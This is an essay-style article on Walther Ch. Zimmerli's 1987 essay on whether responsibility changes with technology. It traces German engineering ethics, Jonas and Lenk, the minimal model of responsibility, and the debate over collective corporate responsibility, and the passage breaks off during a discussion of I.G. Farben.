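# Walther Ch. Zimmerli on responsibility and technological change

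## Responsibility in German engineering ethics before 1987

Walther Christoph Zimmerli (born 6 May 1945 in Zürich) is a Swiss philosopher who asked, in a German essay of 1987, whether responsibility changes when technology does. He studied at Yale College, Göttingen and Zürich, according to his profile at the TUM Institute for Advanced Study in Munich, and in 1978 completed his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship. He held a chair at the Technical University of Braunschweig from 1978 to 1988, according to the entry *Zimmerli, Walter Christoph* in the Niedersächsische Bibliographie, so the essay dates from his time there. He then held chairs at Bamberg and Marburg. From 1999 he headed in turn the private university of Witten/Herdecke, Volkswagen's in-house university (the AutoUni) and the Brandenburg Technical University in Cottbus, and in 2013 he moved to the Humboldt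 University in Berlin. His book *Technologie als "Kultur"* (1997) presents texts from the Braunschweig period. The Old Testament scholar Walther Zimmerli is a different person.

### A relation with several places

Suppose an engineer designing a footbridge underestimates the load on one joint. The contractor follows her design, the joint later gives way, and a man crossing the bridge breaks his leg. Calling the engineer responsible relates at least three things. The first is the bearer of responsibility, the engineer who has to answer. The second is the object she answers for, either the wrong calculation or the broken leg that followed from it. The third is the authority to which she answers (in German, the *Instanz*), which may be a court, the town that ordered the bridge, the injured man or her own conscience.

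In *Technik, Techniker und Verantwortung im 20. Jahrhundert in Deutschland*, the historian Eike-Christian Heine (2016) also asks why the bearer of responsibility has to answer at all, a fourth question taken from the philosopher Micha Werner. Heine insists on this question because the word "responsibility" contains no moral justification of its own. An engineer can answer conscientiously to the wrong authority or by a bad standard.

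Responsibility can also be retrospective or prospective. After the accident, the engineer has a retrospective responsibility to account for what she did. Before it, she already had a prospective responsibility to see that the bridge would carry its load and, if she also looks after its upkeep, to inspect the joint every spring. She has these duties whether or not anything ever breaks, and she can fail in them by doing nothing.

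Lawyers, employers and moralists also mean different things by "responsibility". Legal responsibility is liability before the law. A court may order an engineer or her firm to pay damages, since companies can be liable too. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a job. The engineer must recalculate the loads before she signs a drawing, but a bookkeeper in the same firm who happens to see the drawing has no such duty. Moral responsibility means being answerable for one's conduct by moral standards, whatever the law or the job requires.

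The three usually coincide, but not always. Suppose the engineer discovers her mistake a week before the bridge opens, reports it to her superior, and is told to keep quiet. She may have done everything her post demands by reporting it, but morally she still has to answer to the people who will cross the bridge. Or suppose the joint fails after thirty years, when every legal claim has lapsed. She may still owe the injured man an explanation. In *Handbuch Technikethik*, the philosopher Armin Grunwald (2013) counts conflicts of the first sort, between engineers and the firms that employ them, among the standing tasks of an ethics of technology.

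### How the word reached the engineers

Heine reports findings from Kurt Bayertz's short history of the concept, published in 1995. The German word *Verantwortung* (responsibility) dates from the second half of the fifteenth century, but neither it nor an equivalent term appears in ethical writings from Aristotle to Kant. Max Weber later did much to popularise it by contrasting an ethic of conviction with an ethic of responsibility, which gives weight to foreseeable consequences. Bayertz attributed the word's later success to the spread of risk, arguing that people in industrial societies talk about responsibility everywhere because those societies produce dangers everywhere.

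Heine finds this explanation insufficient. If danger were enough to start a debate about the ethics of engineering, the First World War, the first fully industrialised war, should have started one, but he found only scattered moral demands on engineers between 1890 and 1930. Friedrich Dessauer made an early one in 1926, when he described the meaning of technology as service to one's fellow human beings and made engineers responsible for achieving it. The Second World War did not immediately start a debate either. At the Nuremberg trial Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, could present himself as an efficient technician whose skills the regime had misused. Heine suggests that war may have narrowed the authority to which people thought they had to answer, so that Germans and Americans alike saw themselves as answerable to their own nation. His evidence consists of a few case studies,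 and he calls the results provisional. They show that risk alone does not bring about an ethical debate, but they leave open what does.

In May 1950 the Association of German Engineers (VDI), influenced by the experience of the war, held a conference in Kassel on "the responsibility of the engineer". The conference produced a six-paragraph declaration, the *Bekenntnis des Ingenieurs* (the engineer's profession of faith), which set out what this responsibility involved. Oddly, as Heine points out, the declaration never uses the word "responsibility". Its date fits the history given in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and engineering*, according to which German engineers had no formal codes before the 1950s, while English engineers had them from the middle of the nineteenth century and American engineers from about 1900.

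Heine mentions debates in the VDI of the 1950s about a code of ethics, and in 1956 the association set up a central group to draw engineers out of the isolated specialist thinking of the war years. The VDI issued its next formal statement, *Ethische Grundsätze des Ingenieurberufs*, only in 2002. Its foreword cites the 1950 text as the last previous statement of engineers' special responsibility, and the word "responsibility" now appears in the first sentence of the preamble. Engineers therefore adopted the term mainly between 1950 and 2002, and much of the work on it took place outside the VDI.

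In 1957 eighteen nuclear scientists in Göttingen issued a public appeal while West Germany was debating atomic weapons for its army. One of them, Max Born, later wrote that technology had devalued ethics because the path between a human activity and its final effect was so long and complex. The philosopher Hans Lenk quotes Born in his 1981 paper *Herausforderung der Ethik durch technologische Macht* ("the challenge to ethics from technological power"). Lenk rejects Born's despair but grants that he had a point.

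Many people denied that engineering itself raised moral questions. Grunwald recalls that the view of technology as value-neutral remained common into the 1990s. On this view, a device is only a means, and moral questions begin when somebody uses it. The faulty footbridge is a problem for this view, because the man who broke his leg was using the bridge exactly as its designer intended.

In the 1970s engineers discussed professional codes and an oath modelled on the Hippocratic one, and in 1975 genetic engineers meeting at Asilomar in California committed themselves to precaution in their own research. The dispute over nuclear power spread talk of "responsibility" beyond professional circles. Heine summarises a local study by Christian Götter of the conflict over the power station at Stade in northern Germany. At the start of the decade, "responsibility" there meant the proper division of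 competences between the operator and the supervising authorities, which is role responsibility. Church critics answered with an undivided responsibility for the whole of creation, and secular critics later replaced creation with humanity or nature. By the 1980s each camp was calling the other irresponsible, with opponents attacking the nuclear lobby and supporters complaining of scaremongering. Heine notes that a word used this way by both sides quickly loses content.

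### Jonas: what technology does to action

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who had emigrated and taught in New York, published *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (later translated as *The Imperative of Responsibility*) in 1979, in the middle of this quarrel. Grunwald calls the book, subtitled as an ethics for technological civilisation, the breakthrough for philosophical discussion of the ethics of technology. Jonas starts from the claim that modern technology has changed the nature of human action itself. Earlier ethics, he held, dealt with people who met face to face, and nobody blamed an agent for the unintended later effects of an act that was well meant, well considered and well performed. He had three main reasons for thinking that technology had changed human action.

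One difficulty is the number of contributors. Jonas wrote that the old rules of justice, mercy and honesty still hold between neighbours, but that a sphere of collective action has grown alongside them in which, in the words Lenk quotes, "doer, deed and effect are no longer the same". The footbridge belongs mostly to the old sphere, since one can point to a calculation and to the person who made it. On a motorway bridge, by contrast, many cars add to the exhaust, and no driver's share does noticeable harm. Lenk explains that with air pollution and pesticides, several substances, each below its toxic level, can add up or react together and jointly cross the threshold. Where only the combination causes harm, nobody can assign the cause to a single polluter, so the rule that the polluter pays cannot be applied.

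The effects are also remote, reaching people who have no dealings with the agent, including people not yet born. They accumulate, and some cannot be undone. Jonas pointed out that the causal reach of technical action has grown faster than anyone's ability to foresee its consequences, so people are responsible for more than they can know. Lenk's own paper contains an unintended example. Jonas feared that even clean fusion energy would heat the planet and melt the polar ice. Lenk found this greatly overdramatised for the time being, citing the immense expanses of ice one sees when flying over the Arctic, which have proved a poor guide to how much heating the ice can withstand.

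New technical powers also allow people to damage the biosphere as a whole, or at least large systems within it, beyond repair. In earlier centuries, nature was the stable background of human action, and a town could damage its river without disrupting the larger cycles of nature. Jonas argued that once nature became vulnerable to technical intervention, it became an object of responsibility, something held in trust.

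From this Jonas derived a second concept of responsibility. The familiar concept attributes past deeds to those who caused them, which he regarded as a precondition of morality but not yet morality itself. The new one concerns what is still to be done. I am responsible for a thing because it depends on me: "The thing becomes mine because the power is mine." His models are the parent and the statesman. Parents have a duty to feed their infant, though it owes them nothing in return, because the power is entirely theirs. Applied to humanity as a whole, this concept yields a new imperative to act only in ways whose effects are compatible with the continuance of genuine human life on earth. Individuals may risk their own lives, but not the existence of later generations for the benefit of the present one.

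Kant had taught that "ought" implies "can". Jonas reversed the formula and derived the duty from the ability, arguing that the ability to do something brings with it a duty to control its use. His view is nearly the reverse of a technocratic slogan of the time with which it is easily confused, "can implies ought", according to which engineers should build whatever they are able to build. Edward Teller, who helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, said something close to the slogan in a 1975 interview. Lenk adds that the slogan is in any case false as a description of how engineers behave, because only about five per cent of patents ever reach production.

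Lenk admired Jonas's book but disputed much of it. He thought the imperative was less new than Jonas claimed, since Kant had already demanded respect for humanity as an end in itself, and one can extend that demand to future people and to groups of agents without distorting it. He remarked that Jonas's imperative, like Kant's, addresses the individual agent first. He also saw no reason to limit the objects of responsibility to living things, and asked whether landscapes might count too.

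Lenk's most useful correction is to Jonas's account of the two concepts, which can read as though care for the future replaces answering for the past. Lenk replied that both remain in force, the older one strict and narrow, the newer one wider. He is surely right, since the engineer's duty to inspect the bridge joint next spring does not excuse last year's miscalculation. In Lenk's view, large technical systems make the older responsibility harder to assign and harder to carry.

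### *Technik und Ethik*

In the same paper Lenk complained that "technology and ethics" was still neglected in Germany. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State had begun a three-year project on engineering ethics, and Harvard had made professional ethics a compulsory part of its undergraduate programme, while German universities had done almost nothing. Hans Sachsse, an industrial chemist turned philosopher, had written the only German book of the previous decade titled *Technik und Verantwortung* (1972).

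Six years later Lenk and Günter Ropohl, another philosopher of technology, edited *Technik und Ethik* for the Stuttgart paperback publisher Reclam. Ropohl later described such work as part of a shift in the philosophy of technology from an idealist and speculative style to one that dealt with social and moral questions and with method. In their introduction the editors distinguished morality, the rules of good conduct that bind people in a given society, from ethics, the philosophical discipline that critically examines those rules and tries to justify principles of good and just action. For example, the rule that engineers sign only what they have checked belongs to morality, while the questions of why it binds them and whether it is enough for a motorway or a reactor belong to ethics. The volume collected essays on ethical questions of this kind.

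Jonas contributed five reasons why technology is a subject for ethics. He began from what he called a truism, that people can use the same power for good or ill and can keep or break ethical norms in doing so. Heine, with the engineers of 1914 in mind, replies that historically this was not a truism. Lenk contributed a long essay that sorts the concepts of responsibility in technology.

Zimmerli's essay takes a position between those of Jonas and Lenk. Jonas had concluded that a changed kind of action calls for a new concept of responsibility. Lenk held that the basic ethical impulse had hardly changed, while the conditions for applying it had changed drastically. He also wanted ethics to address collective agents, a demand that philosophers would dispute for the next two decades. Zimmerli's question is which parts of the responsibility relation change if doer, deed and effect have all changed: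 who bears responsibility when thousands contribute, how far it extends when the effects go beyond what anyone can foresee, and whether the result is still responsibility in the old sense.

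## The 1987 essay and its answer

### The limits of forecasting

Four years before his essay on responsibility, Zimmerli wrote about the limits of prediction in *Forecast, Value, and the Recent Phenomenon of Non-Acceptance*, which appeared in English in Durbin and Rapp's *Philosophy and Technology* (1983). The paper is about technology assessment, the organised attempt to predict what a technology will do and judge whether that is desirable. Zimmerli began by discussing it alongside "risk analysis", then turned to the problem of forecasting and the philosophy of history, and ended with the justification of norms and what he called "defensive ethics". Frederichs and Hartmann cite him in *Technikfolgen-Abschätzung und Prognose im Wandel* when they treat technology assessment as, among other things, a forecasting instrument.

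The philosophy of history is relevant to technology assessment because a technology's effects depend partly on choices people have not yet made. Someone assessing the motor car in 1900 could have estimated how many horses it would replace, but could not have foreseen the commuter suburb without knowing where people would choose to live once they owned cars. Even a correct forecast would have left open whether the suburb was a good thing, so an assessor needs values as well as predictions.

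Later writers did not solve the problem. In *The epistemological status and cognitive limits of technology assessment*, Grunwald observes that the literature came to neglect such questions of knowledge in favour of communication and implementation. Grunwald thinks writers neglected them partly out of resignation, not because the questions had been answered.

This matters for responsibility because people usually excuse what nobody could have known. Stahl (2000), in *Das kollektive Subjekt der Verantwortung*, lists the conditions that philosophers commonly set: the bearer of responsibility was free, had some power over the result and knew what would follow. If nobody can forecast the effects of a new technology, nobody meets the last condition, and one can either excuse everybody or give up the condition. Zimmerli gave it up, which Kyora (2000) later attacked in *Grenzen individueller Verantwortung*.

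### Bearer, object and authority

Zimmerli took this step in *Wandelt sich die Verantwortung mit dem technischen Wandel?* ("Does responsibility change with technical change?", 1987), a twenty-page essay in *Technik und Ethik*. Between them, Stahl and Kyora, both writing in a German journal of business ethics, cite three of its claims by page. On page 99, Zimmerli requires the bearer of responsibility to have had a part in the chain of events. On page 106, he extends moral responsibility to consequences that the agent did not or could not expect, and on page 107 he leaves moral responsibility with the individual.

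These claims fit a simple account of responsibility, the minimal model, which later authors credit to Zimmerli and the logician Joseph Bochenski. In the philosopher Katinka Waelbers's 2009 summary, anyone whose action has a certain impact on morally relevant beings may have to answer for it. The person who acted is the bearer of responsibility, the action is its object, and the people affected are the authority. Ropohl later added to the model the consequences, the time perspective and the moral norms by which one judges. The model is hardly original to Zimmerli, since Stahl finds bearer, object and authority in many definitions of responsibility.

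Its choice of authority is more distinctive. The engineer of the footbridge has a contract with the town and an employer who can discipline her, but under the minimal model she owes her justification to the man with the broken leg, who has no contract with anyone. Her contract cannot change that, because whom she answers to depends on whom her work affects. As technology extends the reach of an action, more people are entitled to an explanation, including some whom the person responsible will never meet.

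A person can also be answerable without being guilty. The contractor who built the bridge exactly as drawn may have to explain himself to the injured man, and his explanation may be perfectly good. Much of the dispute over Zimmerli's position looks different once one distinguishes answerability from guilt, because it is easier to accept that a great many people owe an explanation than that they are all guilty.

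The condition on page 99 limits responsibility to those who play at least some role in the chain of events. Stahl cites this as the least power over the outcome that one can require. It includes the engineer, the contractor and the official who approved the drawings, although none of them controlled the whole process, but excludes a bookkeeper at another firm who never heard of the bridge. The larger the technical system, the greater the difference between controlling events and merely having a part in them. Thousands of people contribute to a motorway or a chemical works, and hardly any of them could have prevented a given accident alone. If responsibility required control over the result, often nobody in such a system would be responsible. Requiring only a part in the chain avoids this, but makes a great many people responsible.

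Zimmerli therefore concludes that technical change widens what people are responsible for, because they now set off effects that they cannot calculate. He attributes this difficulty to the particular character of the new technology. In his view, moral responsibility still falls on individual human beings, even where the law holds a company liable, and he refuses to transfer it to groups. Jonas, by contrast, had called for a new concept of responsibility.

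He needed the wider object because he kept the individual as the bearer of responsibility. If he had also kept the requirement of foresight, more and more harm would have had no moral bearer as chains of events grew longer and less predictable. He could have closed this gap by admitting companies or states as bearers, but he asked more of individuals instead. As a result, a person may have to answer for something she had no means of avoiding.

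Zimmerli published the argument several times. *Technische Entwicklung & Ethik* (1988), an article of only six pages in the journal *PhilTech*, used the original question as its subtitle. Another six-page version appeared under the old title in a 1989 collection on responsibility in science and technology. For English readers Zimmerli wrote *Variety in technology, unity in responsibility?* (1988), whose title contrasts the many forms of technology with a single responsibility and is phrased as a question. The title of *Verantwortung des Individuums* (1991) is not a question, and its subtitle calls the responsibility of the individual the "basis of an ethics of technology and science". Stahl cites that paper and the 1987 essay together for the claim that moral responsibility stays with the individual, so Zimmerli did not change his view on this point. The 1987 essay was reprinted in the revised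 and enlarged edition of *Technik und Ethik* in 1993 on the same pages, 92 to 111, so he probably changed little in it.

### Why doing one's job is not enough

Zimmerli did not accept the defence that an individual in a large organisation had only done what her post required. According to Waelbers, Zimmerli and Hans Lenk both granted that role responsibility is important but denied that it is "real" moral responsibility. They understood it as responsibility for a task (Lenk's word is *Aufgabenverantwortlichkeit*), and a person can perform a task well even if nobody ought to perform it. Waelbers gives the example of an executioner who is good at his job because he works efficiently and gives the crowd a good show, which leaves open whether anyone should be an executioner.

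Lenk's *Distributability Problems and Challenges to the Future Resolution of Responsibility Conflicts* gives a further reason. Duties that arise from contracts and agreements need not affect anyone's life, limb, psyche or well-being, and where they do not, one might call them ethically neutral. An engineer who has promised her drawings by Friday has a duty to deliver them then, but usually nothing of moral weight depends on the day.

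The distinction also keeps people from using a narrow job description to escape moral responsibility. Large technical projects divide work into tasks, and each task comes with a description of what its holder need not worry about. Someone who says "This is not my job" may be right about the job. But if role responsibility were the whole of moral responsibility, an organisation could remove its staff's moral responsibility by defining their jobs narrowly enough. This would have been fatal to Zimmerli's account, since it had no collective bearer to take over that responsibility.

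He may have drawn too sharp a line between the two. The engineer has a moral duty to check the joint because it is her job and people rely on her to do it. A role can create moral duties even if it cannot cancel them. Waelbers later built her own proposal on this possibility.

### Answering for what has not happened yet

People who must answer for effects they cannot foresee need to know what they can do beforehand. Zimmerli took up this problem in *Der Stellenwert des technischen Fortschritts aus philosophischer Sicht* (1990), a paper on technical progress for agricultural economists. He argued that progress no longer leads to morality by itself, as the Enlightenment had hoped, and that from now on it must include reflection on its consequences. He remarked that whole libraries already dealt with the fact that assessing the consequences of technology is both necessary and impossible, but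 he did not think this excused anyone from trying.

His solution depends on defining the future as what people want or fear, rather than, as in ordinary speech, whatever is going to happen. He denies that the future will arrive without human involvement. An assessor should therefore judge the technical options now available by the values that people express in their wishes and fears, rather than extrapolate from present trends. A year earlier, he had asked chemical engineers who is responsible for the future, in an article whose subtitle mentions "the task of the engineer".

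Zimmerli would test whether a technical solution is compatible with resources, society, the environment and the future. If a farming region wanted to drain a large bog, the planners would have to ask whether the scheme uses up soil that cannot renew itself, and how it affects nearby smallholders and the streams below. Zimmerli connects compatibility with the future to the room for action that remains to the present generation and its descendants, and he calls it the ethical last resort. The planners would therefore also have to ask whether their grandchildren could still decide to flood the bog again.

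This responsibility is prospective, but it is unusual. An engineer who inspects a bridge joint every spring knows what she is looking for, whereas Zimmerli asks people to take care about effects they cannot specify. Keeping later choices open is a sensible way to do this, since people need not know what their grandchildren will want in order to leave them a choice. The other tests are harder to separate from forecasting than he suggests. To judge that drainage threatens the streams, the planners must believe that it could pollute them or dry them up, and a claim about what could happen is still a prediction. Zimmerli has therefore reduced the foresight that responsibility requires, but he has not eliminated it.

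In the same paper, Zimmerli criticised Jonas, who had described modern technology as restless, driving people on under a "swim or sink" imperative even where they no longer want to go. Zimmerli thought such diagnoses might well be correct, but that they confused technical progress with progress in society and so led to the wrong remedy. He also blamed engineers for the confusion and found many of them completely unreceptive to criticism. He had no patience with moralising Sunday speeches and wanted ethical reflection to take the form of technology assessment, with parameters that specialists would still have to work out.

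### Four preconditions

Waelbers thought that accounts of responsibility from this period had underestimated how devices shape what people do. She accepted Jonas's diagnosis as far as it went, but did not think that distance excuses anyone. A bartender who poisons a random customer's beer, for example, is as responsible as one who poisons a colleague.

Here she follows the French sociologist Bruno Latour. A speed bump makes drivers slow down even when no police officer is present. The castle of Bad Bentheim in Germany has a staircase with crooked steps of different heights, so that attackers in armour had to climb carefully instead of running up. The stairs changed the attackers' aim as well as their speed. Most actions involve many such devices, along with rules and other people, and together they can produce results that nobody intended and that people understand only in hindsight, if at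 all. Latour calls this "black-boxing".

Waelbers argues that it undermines four preconditions the traditional theories share: the bearer of responsibility acted himself, acted freely, knew or could have known the facts, and knew or could have known the relevant norms.

On the requirement of having acted oneself, she points out that artefacts contribute to events alongside the many people involved. If a tourist breaks a leg on the Bentheim stairs, the stairs contributed to the fall, although they can never be morally responsible for it. This makes it harder to explain what happened, but it does little to weaken Zimmerli's position, because he required a part in the chain of events, and adding artefacts to that chain does not remove anyone from it.

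Her case about freedom is the weakest. She contrasts the cashier who hands over the money at gunpoint with computer makers who cannot easily replace the QWERTY keyboard because of existing habits, software and typing courses. She says the layout was designed to slow typists down and keep the hammers of old typewriters from jamming. But a manufacturer with few good options is not in the cashier's position, and an inefficient keyboard is a minor wrong at most.

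The argument about facts is much stronger. Builders in the early twentieth century used asbestos because it reduced the risk of fire, and decades passed before people realised that it could cause cancer. Waelbers connects this with an observation by David Collingridge, a British writer on the control of technology, that people can still change a technology early on but do not yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it has become hard to change. A theory that makes knowledge a condition of responsibility will excuse the early builders, but not a firm that kept selling asbestos after the danger was known. Zimmerli would hold even the early builders answerable. He escapes the objection only because he had already accepted its premise, that foresight fails, and had dropped foresight as a condition of responsibility.

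Norms change with technology too. Waelbers doubts that women would have gone out to work without technologies such as contraceptives and washing machines. She also imagines that genetic screening for intelligence, outrageous when it is expensive and ends in abortion, could become a parental duty once it is cheap and takes place before fertilisation. People cannot consult norms that do not exist yet, which is a good reason for caution in judging them by later standards. But it does not excuse somebody who broke a norm that everyone already knew, such as the norm against endangering children.

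### The diverted traffic

Waelbers tests her view on a case from town planning. A small committee in a wealthy neighbourhood complained about traffic, and the City Council asked a civil servant to deal with it. He ordered traffic locks (barriers against through traffic) for the whole neighbourhood and promised to review the situation after a year. The review showed that many drivers were now avoiding the often jammed main road by cutting through a poorer district where many young families lived. Accidents there had increased significantly, and children had been killed while playing.

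On the minimal model, the civil servant must answer for the deaths because he ordered the barriers, and he must answer to the bereaved families as well as the Council. Following instructions does not excuse him, because a role does not settle the moral question. On Zimmerli's view, he also cannot end the matter by saying that nobody expected the deaths. The councillors who gave the order must answer too, each as an individual, and so must the drivers, who chose the short cut, above all those who hit a child. The committee started the chain of events by complaining. Even the parents, whose supervision Waelbers also mentions, may have had a part in it.

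The minimal model does not rank the people on this long list. A resident who signed a letter about noise has a place in the chain, as does the driver who was going too fast. Their explanations will be very different, and comparing them requires standards of care, knowledge and fairness that the model does not contain. Waelbers similarly complains that Ropohl's fuller version clarifies what responsibility is but does not specify who is responsible for what.

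Her alternative is social role responsibility. She agrees with Zimmerli that carrying out a task is not enough, but thinks that he and Lenk mistook the task for the role. People partly shape their own roles, and a responsible person asks what would be morally best given the role they want to play in society. In her account, people are responsible mainly for the effort that went into an action, rather than for the action itself. They should find out which norms hold in their own field and in the lives of those affected by their decision, imagine how people and devices might change each other's behaviour, and work out their own part.

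For the Council, this means examining whether it granted the request to win the support of well-to-do voters or to make every neighbourhood a comfortable place to live. The civil servant would have to say whether he looked beyond the planning rules, studied how drivers would react and considered that a street can be a short cut for some people and a place to bring up children for others.

These questions are better than "who was in the chain?", and they distinguish a careless official from a careful one. They also reveal a weakness in the case. Waelbers says that nobody could have foreseen the outcome, yet she asks whether the civil servant researched where the traffic would go, which makes sense only if he might have found out. Drivers who can no longer use one street will look for another, particularly when the main road is jammed, so he could have predicted the detour, though he may not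 have foreseen the deaths. Applying Zimmerli's test of social compatibility before the building work began would have directed attention to the same poorer district.

The two models differ when the official has been careful. Suppose the civil servant had commissioned a traffic study, consulted both neighbourhoods and drawn up several scenarios, and the children had still died. Under social role responsibility he would have done all that anyone could ask, but under Zimmerli's account he would still owe the parents an explanation, even though he would have an excellent one. Zimmerli's account seems right. A decent official would not send the families his file of scenarios and consider the matter closed, and they would have reason to resent it if he did.

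Waelbers offers more help with future decisions, because she tells the official what to investigate and whose lives to consider. But her account depends less on roles than she suggests, since asking what is morally best in a role means judging the role by a standard outside it, as Zimmerli and Lenk had insisted on doing. She also leaves open how much effort one can demand of overworked people, and whether they should risk their careers when somebody else will do the job anyway. A civil servant with forty other files could fairly ask how many scenarios he must draw up before he orders a barrier, and on her model most of his responsibility depends on the answer.

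## The dispute over collective responsibility, 1988 to 2009

The civil servant with forty other files might ask why he should answer for the diverted traffic when the City Council, as a body, should not. The Council employed him, set his workload and gave the order. On Zimmerli's account, a court may hold the Council liable, but moral responsibility stays with its members and employees. Zimmerli wrote a separate essay on legal and moral responsibility, *Rechtliche und moralische Verantwortung* (1987), published in the same year as his better-known one.

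It makes sense to treat legal and moral responsibility differently. The law can create bearers of responsibility because it defines what counts as one. Once registered, a company can own property, be sued under its own name and pay damages out of that property. A judge doesn't have to ask whether the company exists in any deeper sense. Registration can't create moral responsibility, because someone who answers morally has to understand a reproach and be able to regret what she did. It is hard to say what in a company could do that apart from the people in it.

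### Careless language or bad metaphysics

Stahl reports that critics sometimes call the term "collective responsibility" careless usage or bad metaphysics, citing "Zimmerli 1994", pages 12 and 183. Zimmerli's *Unternehmenskultur* (1994) occupies only pages 3 to 15 of a volume about responsibility for technology in companies, which he edited with Volker Brennecke, so page 183 is in someone else's contribution. Stahl also cites page 297 under Zimmerli's name elsewhere in his article, so he probably used the label for the whole book. Zimmerli can safely be counted among the term's critics in 1994, but not credited with both phrases, because Stahl does not match them to the pages.

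The complaint about language has some merit. Busse (1999), in *Attribution von Verantwortung durch Metaphernanalyse*, a computer science dissertation from Tübingen, distinguishes two meanings of "collective". In a family feud, each member stands in for the others and may be punished for what a cousin did. When miners strike, the verb describes what the group does, because one miner staying at home does not make a strike. Someone who says that a firm polluted a river could mean either.

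Busse leaves open whether institutions can bear responsibility, but he shows how a sceptic could attribute their responsibility to individuals instead. Where equals act together, as in a string quartet or a bank robbery, any of them could have endangered the joint action by refusing to take part, so each is responsible for not refusing. In an organisation with divided tasks, a person's responsibility depends partly on her post and especially on her power to change how the organisation distributes posts and information. Zimmerli's position requires that claims about institutions can be translated into claims about individuals in this way. If every true sentence about a guilty company can be restated as sentences about guilty people, there is no need to treat the company itself as a bearer of responsibility.

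### Consequences nobody expected

Zimmerli's claim about unexpected consequences, which Kyora quotes to attack it, does not distinguish between consequences people failed to expect and consequences they could not have expected. A chemist who never checked whether a solvent attacks the seals of its drums did not expect the leak, but she could have, and few people would think it unfair to hold her responsible for it. The chemists who introduced CFC refrigerants around 1930 could not have expected a hole in the ozone layer, so holding people responsible needs a special defence only in their case.

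Zimmerli seems to have had in mind strict liability, under which someone owes compensation for damage whether or not she was at fault. Kyora objects that Zimmerli treats strict liability as legal responsibility in general, when it is an exception in German civil law and does not exist in German criminal law. He also resents Zimmerli's description of narrower conceptions of responsibility as medieval.

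Kyora makes three further objections, citing the philosopher Weyma Lübbe. First, Zimmerli does not explain how anyone is to call such people to account. Second, holding them responsible cannot prevent similar events, because by assumption they could not have avoided the original ones. Third, people will not change their behaviour in response to a responsibility that falls on them whatever they do.

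All three concern the usefulness of the practice more than its fairness, and the last two depend on Kyora's hasty inference that people cannot prevent a harm they could not foresee. People can avoid an unforeseen harm by not introducing a technology, or by introducing it in reversible steps. Lenk recommends the second course in *Distributability Problems and Challenges to the Future Resolution of Responsibility Conflicts*, referring to Karl Popper's piecemeal engineering. He also mentions the European Community's 1985 agreement on product liability, which makes producers liable without proof of fault, and hopes that it will deter them. If he is right, holding producers responsible regardless of fault can still change their behaviour, at least when it costs them money.

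On fairness, Lenk is closer to Kyora than to Zimmerli. He thinks people cannot be held morally responsible for consequences they could not have known about, even if they caused them. He also discusses a proposal by the American philosopher Paul Thompson that nearly justifies Zimmerli's claim. Thompson treats imposing a risk as an act in itself, and people may have to answer for it even if they were never willing to let the eventual harm happen. A firm that releases a new compound by the tonne cannot know what it will do in the upper atmosphere, but its chemists know they are releasing something whose effects nobody has studied.

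This makes it fair to ask the CFC chemists for an explanation, and for help in finding a substitute once the damage came to light, but not to blame them for the ozone hole. If Zimmerli meant blame, he was wrong, and because "responsibility" can mean either, he can switch between the two meanings without saying so. Asking only individuals is also unfair in practice, because a retired laboratory chemist cannot replace the world's refrigerators, while the company that employed him might at least replace its own.

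### Stahl's case for collective bearers

Stahl's article starts from this mismatch. He published it while he was a doctoral student at Witten/Herdecke, the university Zimmerli then headed. He argues that in modern technology and business, individuals often lack the knowledge and power that responsibility is supposed to require. No single engineer can take responsibility for "technology", and no manager, however senior, can take it for "the economy". Stahl calls this the "loss of the subject", a term he borrows from the philosopher Christoph Hubig.

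Hubig also argues, in *Technikbewertung auf der Basis einer Institutionenethik*, that using technology opens some possibilities and permanently closes others, and that in modern society mainly institutions and organisations decide which. Zimmerli had made the room for action left to later generations his ethical last resort. If Hubig is right, Zimmerli asked individuals to protect something they largely cannot control.

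Stahl's remedy is to require only that a bearer of responsibility be an agent, not a person. A group counts as an agent if one can no longer clearly assign the result of its actions to its members. He notices that this definition nearly assumes what he wants to prove, so he offers independent grounds for thinking that companies exist over and above their members. A company, he argues, can survive the replacement of everyone in it and can respond to moral criticism. Companies also claim moral rights such as freedom, and whoever claims rights should accept duties.

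Zimmerli's best-known comparison is between a company and the human body. A company consists of people and would cease to exist without them, but a person likewise consists of cells, and nobody concludes that human responsibility belongs to the cells. He asks why a system of people cannot be responsible if a system of cells can.

The comparison between a company and a person made of cells refutes one bad argument, that a thing made of parts can never be responsible because only its parts are real. It gives Stahl little further support. Nobody is tempted to blame cells, because they cannot understand a reproach, but the members of a company can, so they are already candidates for the responsibility that Stahl wants to give to the whole. He would have to show that some responsibility remains after each member has answered for her share. A company's survival through changes of membership is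 not evidence of this, since a river also survives the replacement of its water.

Peter French, an American philosopher, had gone further in 1979 and called corporations moral persons because, he argued, they can form and carry out intentions. Stahl asks whether a merger would then be cannibalism. Patricia Werhane had tried to avoid the metaphysics by calling companies secondary agents, which consist only of people yet are morally accountable. Stahl thinks she differs from French only in wording, since both end up with something beyond the company's members.

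He also points out that companies have more power and resources than individuals, cope better with complexity and last longer. In his view, it would be a category mistake to infer from these advantages that companies are morally responsible. The advantages show only that such responsibility would be workable if one accepted it. He concludes that whether to accept it depends on a basic conviction about whether groups can exist in their own right, which no observation can settle.

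One of Zimmerli's own examples is hard for his theory to explain. Around 2000, German companies were paying compensation to people who had been forced to work for them during the Second World War. Most of the managers who had used the forced labourers were dead. Many people still thought the payments made moral sense, though it is not obvious which living individuals owed them. Zimmerli could reply that the debt was legal or political, or that present managers had their own duty to put right what they had inherited, but neither reply accounts for the idea that the firm itself owed the debt.

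Zimmerli and Aßländer (1995) wrote a two-page column for a management magazine, *Unternehmen in der Verantwortung*, on the responsibility of companies. They followed it in the next issue with *Verantwortung in Unternehmen*, on responsibility inside companies. The distinction in the titles is compatible with Zimmerli's older view, since the responsibility of companies could be legal and the responsibility inside them moral.

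### I.G. Farben and the accessory

Kyora rejected both remedies, Zimmerli's wider individual responsibility and collective responsibility, a few months before Stahl's article appeared in the same journal. He thought people turn to them because they have too crude an idea of what an individual can be responsible for.

His hard case is the chemical company I.G. Farben, which used concentration camp prisoners to build a plant at Auschwitz and put up a camp for them on the site. Nearly 30,000 of the prisoners who worked there were murdered, most in Birkenau. After the war the occupying powers broke the company up, but Kyora does not count this as a punishment because their main aim was to make the German chemical industry more competitive. In the criminal trial of 23 senior managers in Nuremberg, the court convicted the five in charge of the Auschwitz site for using prisoners, because they had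 seen the conditions themselves.

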